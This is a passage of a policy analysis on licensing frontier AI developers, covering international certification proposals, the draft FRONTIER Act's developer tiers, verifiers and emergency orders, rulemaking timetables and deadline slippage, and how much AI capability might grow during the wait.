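Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating tests for every country, but it requires the most trust. Britain was unwilling to rely on foreign gambling regulators, and even EU members have doubts about each other's crypto licenses. Countries could begin by accepting each other's test results while making their own licensing decisions. This would save developers much of the work, since the tests are the expensive part of an application.

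In 2023, Trager and his coauthors proposed an international body that would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Each country would license its own developers. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries the chips needed to develop AI. Governments that wanted to keep this trade would then have a reason to regulate their developers. The import ban could be hard to apply, because customs officers can't tell whether somebody used an unlicensed model to design a car part.

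In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield prefers an agency that inspects companies and data centers itself, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A second agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Critics say the nuclear comparison fails because software is intangible. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the training run, which needs huge amounts of equipment and power. His plan depends on training continuing to need those resources, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make the plan much less compelling.

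Belfield expects national rules to come first and the agency to grow out of cooperation between national testing bodies. The IAEA's first inspection rules, from around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a possible national stage, in which each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues separate licenses for large training runs, big data centers, and applications built on licensed models.

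In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement, led by the US and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Under such a halt, governments wouldn't have to decide which models were safe, so they could do without most of the standards and expert reviewers that licensing needs. They would need much better knowledge of where the chips are, because one hidden cluster could undermine the halt. A country that builds a good register of chips therefore prepares for both licensing and a halt.

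### Whether licensing drives developers away

Companies move when a rule depends on location. When Britain based its gambling license requirement on where an operator's equipment was, British gamblers' money went largely to operators in places like Gibraltar, though lower taxes also drew operators there. Once Britain based the requirement on where the customer was, operators could no longer avoid the license by moving their servers.

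Computing can also move quickly. When China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in 2021, its share of the world's mining fell from about 44% in May to zero in July, according to researchers at Cambridge University. The US share roughly doubled between April and August, to 35%. But by January 2022 China was back to about a fifth, apparently because many miners had gone into hiding instead of leaving. Bitcoin machines work almost anywhere with cheap power, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. But an AI developer that could rent enough machines abroad wouldn't have to move any.

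A company can leave a market without relocating. After New York began licensing cryptocurrency companies in 2015, several stopped serving New Yorkers, including Kraken, an exchange based in California. Customers in New York lost some choice, but the companies' research and staff stayed where they were.

None of these cases is very close to frontier AI, but they suggest that requiring a license only for training would push some training abroad, and that requiring one for sales as well would remove much of the reason to move. Chip controls make moving even less attractive. A US developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose its exemption from the new export rule, and its chips there would need a license.

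### Acting before other countries

There are reasons to wait besides the worry that foreign developers would catch up during a domestic pause. A country bears the burden of its own rules, while everyone shares the benefits. A country that adopts strict rules early also has less to offer in negotiations. And a government that has already promised to restrain its companies can't easily threaten to let them race if talks fail.

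The case for going first is partly practical. A government can't recognize foreign licenses, pass an audit or promise to enforce a treaty until it has its own agency and register. The US also hosts most of the leading developers and controls much of the chip supply, so its rules would cover a large part of frontier development even if no other country followed. Both advantages could shrink if other countries develop their own chips and models.

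If a country requires licenses before others do, how far its developers fall behind depends on how long approval takes. Suppose a developer starts two large training runs a year and the agency takes 30 days to approve each one. If the developer could do nothing else in the meantime, it would lose 60 days a year, which is a lot when open models are so close behind. If it could apply while still preparing the run, it might lose almost no time. A review before release delays sales, but the developer can keep doing research while it waits. Registration and incident reports cause even less delay, so the argument for waiting until other countries act is weakest for those requirements and strongest for a long domestic pause.

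Talks between the US and China haven't yet changed this. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over chip controls when he met President Xi in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Axios reported that the two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The US also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither step commits either country to license its developers or recognize the other's rules. The incident channel might help with licensing if the two countries later used it to notify each other of very large training runs.

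The US could also offer to ease chip controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make that harder, since a president couldn't offer chips that the law forbids Commerce to license. Congress could keep the option open by allowing sales to any country whose developers accept inspections as strict as those in the US.

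## A worked timetable from enactment to the first full licenses

The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that check AI developers, but not the developers themselves, who could still train and release models without official approval. The bill is still useful for a worked timetable because it would create an office, a register, audits and deadlines, all of which a law that licensed developers would need.

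*US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists six sponsors from both parties, led by Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. The bill's schedule has already slipped. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one cosponsor was pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and a December floor vote. On November 19 his main cosponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined revisions instead, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. The timetable here uses the July text because nobody has published the full revised text.

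### What the July text requires

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three sizes. Each size also has the duties of the sizes below it.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
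| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a size. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore have only the lightest duties, even if its unreleased model was the most capable in the world.

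A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds by rule, but not lower them. This is a weakness because the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds every two years, and any change would take at least 180 days to take effect.

The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, which avoids the delay that held back the CFPB. Under secretaries normally need confirmation, though, so a developer might argue in court that this one does too. Fees from large developers would pay for the register, but the bill doesn't authorize money for the rest of the office.

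The register would collect almost the same information as New York's. A large developer that trained or operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty but still very little for a company of that size.

Audits and assessments are separate duties under the bill. An auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while a verifier assesses whether the framework is good enough. Only the verifier needs a license. The Under Secretary must first find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its testing plan is adequate. Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty for poor work.

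If a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The July text doesn't require it to carry out the recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revisions would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

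### How the emergency orders would work

Under the bill, only an emergency order from the commerce secretary can stop a model. The secretary must first find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The order can cover training, release or internal use. It also applies to later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so a developer couldn't avoid it by distilling the model into a new one.

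A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the secretary has five days left to issue a final order. Officials have a strong reason to be on time, because once the provisional order lapses, the secretary can't issue another without materially different facts.

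A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 135 days before the first renewal. Until the final order, the developer could go to court only to claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. If the June 2026 export controls had been a provisional order, they would have ended before a judge could consider the evidence.

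The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export letter on those grounds, though officials could still try to justify one on others, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

### When each duty begins

The bill has no general effective date, and a US law without one takes effect when the president signs it. Several duties have their own later dates.

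| Time after enactment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Emergency orders become available, state laws on the same subjects give way, and new models need a public report |
| 180 days | Three rules are due, along with confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks |
| 1 year | Large developers must have a published framework, a registration and an auditor |
| 1 year after the first verifier gets a license | Very large developers must have hired a verifier |
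| At least every 6 months from then on | Verifiers file assessment reports |

The three rules would set minimum contents for safety frameworks, procedures for licensing verifiers, and tests for whether a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter.

Under this schedule, state requirements would end before their federal replacements began. The July text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A state could argue that its existing law isn't new, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California would lose its framework requirement that day, and the federal one wouldn't apply until July 1, 2028. The federal channel for incident reports wouldn't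 be due until December 28, 2027. Companies might voluntarily keep following the state rules in the meantime, but no one could enforce them.

Trahan's revisions would close much of this gap by letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Industry wants one rulebook, and Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements could drive smaller services out of some states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to overriding state laws for three years, the limit in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The July text has no end date. Even if Congress prefers a single national standard, it could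 let each state duty continue until the federal replacement is in force.

### The critical path to the first assessment

The first verifier's report is the bill's closest equivalent to a first license decision. The longest chain of steps leading to it includes the verifier rule. Durations are in months.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Under Secretary | 1 | 6 | Assumed |
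| Write the draft verifier rule and get it through White House review | 2 | 6 | Assumed |
| Take public comments | 1 | 2 | Observed in ordinary US rulemaking |
| Finish the rule | 2 | 10 | Assumed, with the fast case ending at the statutory 180 days |
| License the first verifier | 3 | 9 | Assumed, because the bill sets no deadline |
| Very large developers hire a verifier | 1 | 12 | Fast assumed, slow statutory |
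| Verifier files its first report | 3 | 6 | Fast assumed, slow statutory |
| **Total** | **13** | **51** | |

With enactment in July 2027, the first report would arrive in August 2028 in the fast case and October 2031 in the slow one.

The fast case probably needs luck, because the White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule and another 90 to review the final version. Two full reviews would use up all 180 days. The 16 federal rules that GAO studied in 2009 took about four years on average, and the quickest took about a year. The slow case allows two years for the rule, about half that average.

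Even if every official met every deadline, the process could take 27 months: six for the rule, three to license a verifier, 12 for developers to hire one and six for the report. The year for hiring a verifier is almost half of the total, so shortening it would help more than adding staff to the agency. Developers are given that long because a single newly licensed verifier couldn't serve every very large developer at once. Congress could give them the same protection by setting a 90-day deadline and letting the Under Secretary extend it if verifiers were fully booked.

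The missing deadline for the first license is more worrying. An Under Secretary who disliked the program could publish the verifier rule on time and then reject every applicant as unqualified. The duty to hire a verifier would never begin, and no official would have broken a deadline. The framework, audit and registration duties don't have this problem because they start after a year whatever the agency does. If the framework rule is late, though, developers will have to write their frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

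In the fast case, a verifier could be working by month 10, two months before the law requires companies to have a framework for it to assess. Most of these companies already publish a framework under California's law, so the verifier could assess that first.

### What happens when an agency misses a deadline

US agencies often miss statutory deadlines. GAO examined more than 300 actions with deadlines under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and reported in 2005 that the Environmental Protection Agency had missed about three quarters of those deadlines, many by more than two years. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that created the CFPB, passed in 2010. Four years later, 280 of its rulemaking deadlines had gone by and regulators had finished only a little over half of those rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

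Both laws gave agencies an unusually large amount of work at once, so these figures may overstate the risk for a bill with three rules. But those agencies had experienced staff, which an AI office wouldn't have. The departments wrote the 2002 pathogen rules quickly, but they did so by skipping the comment period at first. The FRONTIER Act requires ordinary rulemaking, which allows that shortcut only for "good cause", and courts interpret the phrase narrowly. The AI Kill Switch Act's schedule is even more optimistic than FRONTIER's, giving the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast.

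An agency that misses a deadline rarely loses its power to act. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that the government can usually act late unless Congress has said otherwise. People who want the rule can sue, but lawsuits also take time. A food safety law enacted in January 2011 gave the FDA 18 months to write rules on preventing contamination in factories. The FDA missed the deadline, and consumer groups sued in August 2012. They won in April 2013, and the FDA and the groups then agreed on new dates. The main rule came out in September 2015, more than three years late.

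Courts are even less helpful to a company waiting for a decision on its own application. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drug applications. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the agency was late but refused to order a decision, because moving Barr to the front of the line would only push other companies back. An AI developer with an overdue license application could expect the same result if the agency had a backlog.

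Congress can avoid relying on the courts by specifying in the law what happens when the government misses a review deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model before release, extendable by another 30. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. As in the 2024 Senate bill, a missed deadline would count as approval, so a shortage of reviewers would allow the release of untested models.

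### Adding a license to train

None of the steps so far gives a developer a license. Suppose Congress also required a license for any training run above 10^26 operations. The agency would need to write standards for safe training and review applications. In this example, the register opens in month 3, the standards are ready in month 12, and a review takes three months, so the first full licenses come in month 15. If the standards took 24 months, the first licenses would come in month 27.

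Congress could regulate developers in one of three ways until full licenses are available. It could register them and leave them otherwise free. It could give a provisional license to each existing developer that files a short form and accepts some basic conditions written into the statute. Or it could stop all covered training until licenses are available, much as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. The comparison assumes that models already on sale stay on sale and that emergency orders are available throughout.

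| Month | Register first | Provisional licenses first | Pause first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new control | Developers have promised to protect weights, report incidents and admit testers, but few officials can check | Covered training is illegal in the US |
| 6 | Officials know who is training what, but can't refuse | Inspections have begun, and officials can suspend a license for a breach | Training is still illegal, and officials look for hidden runs |
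| 12 | Standards are ready and applications arrive, while training continues without permission | Full applications arrive, and basic conditions still apply | Full applications arrive, and training is still illegal |
| 24, on time | Training needs a full license | Training needs a full license | Training needs a full license |
| 24, standards a year late | Training still needs no permission | Basic conditions still apply, unless the provisional licenses have expired | Training is still illegal |

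If ten developers each start two large runs a year, 25 runs will begin in the 15 months before the first license, or 45 if that license takes 27 months. If registration comes first, officials would hear about nearly all of these runs but couldn't refuse any. A delay extends the period in which the public has the least protection, and developers have no reason to complain about it.

With provisional licenses, the same runs could go ahead under conditions. These licenses would be weakest in the first few months, when the agency has hardly anyone to check whether developers are keeping their promises. If they expired in month 18 and the first full licenses came in month 27, every developer would have to stop for nine months because the agency was late. If they had no expiry date, rules meant for the first year would still be the only rules more than two years on.

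The pause is the only one of the three that controls training from the first day, and on paper it leaves no gap in the US. An extra year of delay would cost developers up to about $525 million for the 30,000 chips in the earlier example, and would give foreign developers another year to train without American competition.

All three orders depend on the agency clearing its first applications. If 20 applications were waiting in month 15, and the agency then decided five a month while receiving two new ones, it would clear the backlog in nearly seven months, by about month 22. If it could decide only three a month, it would need 20 months.

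Some of these orders can overlap. A single form could serve as both the registration and the application for a provisional license, so Congress could choose provisional licenses and still keep the register. Congress could also pause only the very largest training runs, which would leave the agency with a few urgent applications to decide instead of 20.

### How far AI could move during the wait

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, offers one way to compare these delays with AI progress. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of:

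G = 2^(t / d)

Recent growth has been close to a doubling every four months. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

| Time after enactment | Growth if d = 4 | Growth if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (rules due) | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 13 months (fast first assessment) | 9.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 27 months (every FRONTIER deadline met, or late first license to train) | 108-fold | 14-fold |

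A 23-fold longer horizon raises a model's chance of finishing a given job by less than 23-fold, and it doesn't make the model 23 times as dangerous. Under the simplified success formula used earlier for METR's tests, a model with an eight-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task about 17% of the time. That rises to 36% after 180 days of growth at the faster rate and 82% after 18 months. This is still a big change for the people writing the standards, because models would go from usually failing at a week's work to usually succeeding while the standards were being written.

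The time horizon has serious limits as a measure. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear right answer, and models tend to do worse on messier work. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is low for work a company would rely on. An eight-hour horizon that grew 23-fold would reach about 181 hours, far beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so nobody could confirm the growth with the current tests. The trend could also slow if developers ran short of chips or money, or speed up if AI took over more of the research. The horizon also doesn't measure safeguards, which may improve during the same months.

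The growth figures are most useful for deciding what to put in the rules. Even at the slower rate, the weaknesses of today's models, such as their tendency to lose track of long tasks, may be gone before a rule takes effect, so an agency shouldn't write a standard around them.

### Work that can start early or run side by side

Officials could do a good deal before Congress passes a statute. CAISSI could draft the verifier rule, publish questions about it and collect answers, though it would still have to take formal comments after enactment. It could also write the application form and run trial assessments with willing companies. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to have auditors by then, so the first trials could use those auditors. Officials would need a statute only for the binding steps of compelling a developer to answer, granting a license and imposing a fine.

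After enactment, the three rulemakings, the register and the reporting channels can all proceed at the same time, because none legally depends on another. But they would all need the same few lawyers and technical experts, so a new office might do better to finish the verifier rule first and publish the rule on modifications a few months later.

Early work brings the first assessment forward only if it shortens the critical path. A finished register would be valuable for other reasons, but it wouldn't make the verifiers' reports arrive any sooner. Three changes would shorten the slow case considerably:

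| Change | Months saved in the slow case |
|---|---|
| Name an official in the statute who can act as Under Secretary from day one | 6 |
| Have the draft rule nearly ready, so that officials can publish it within a month | 5 |
| Give developers three months to hire a verifier instead of 12 | 9 |

Together these changes would cut the slow case from 51 months to 31. Two of them need only a few words in the bill. A deadline for deciding the first verifiers' applications would need one more sentence, and without it the 31 months is only an estimate.
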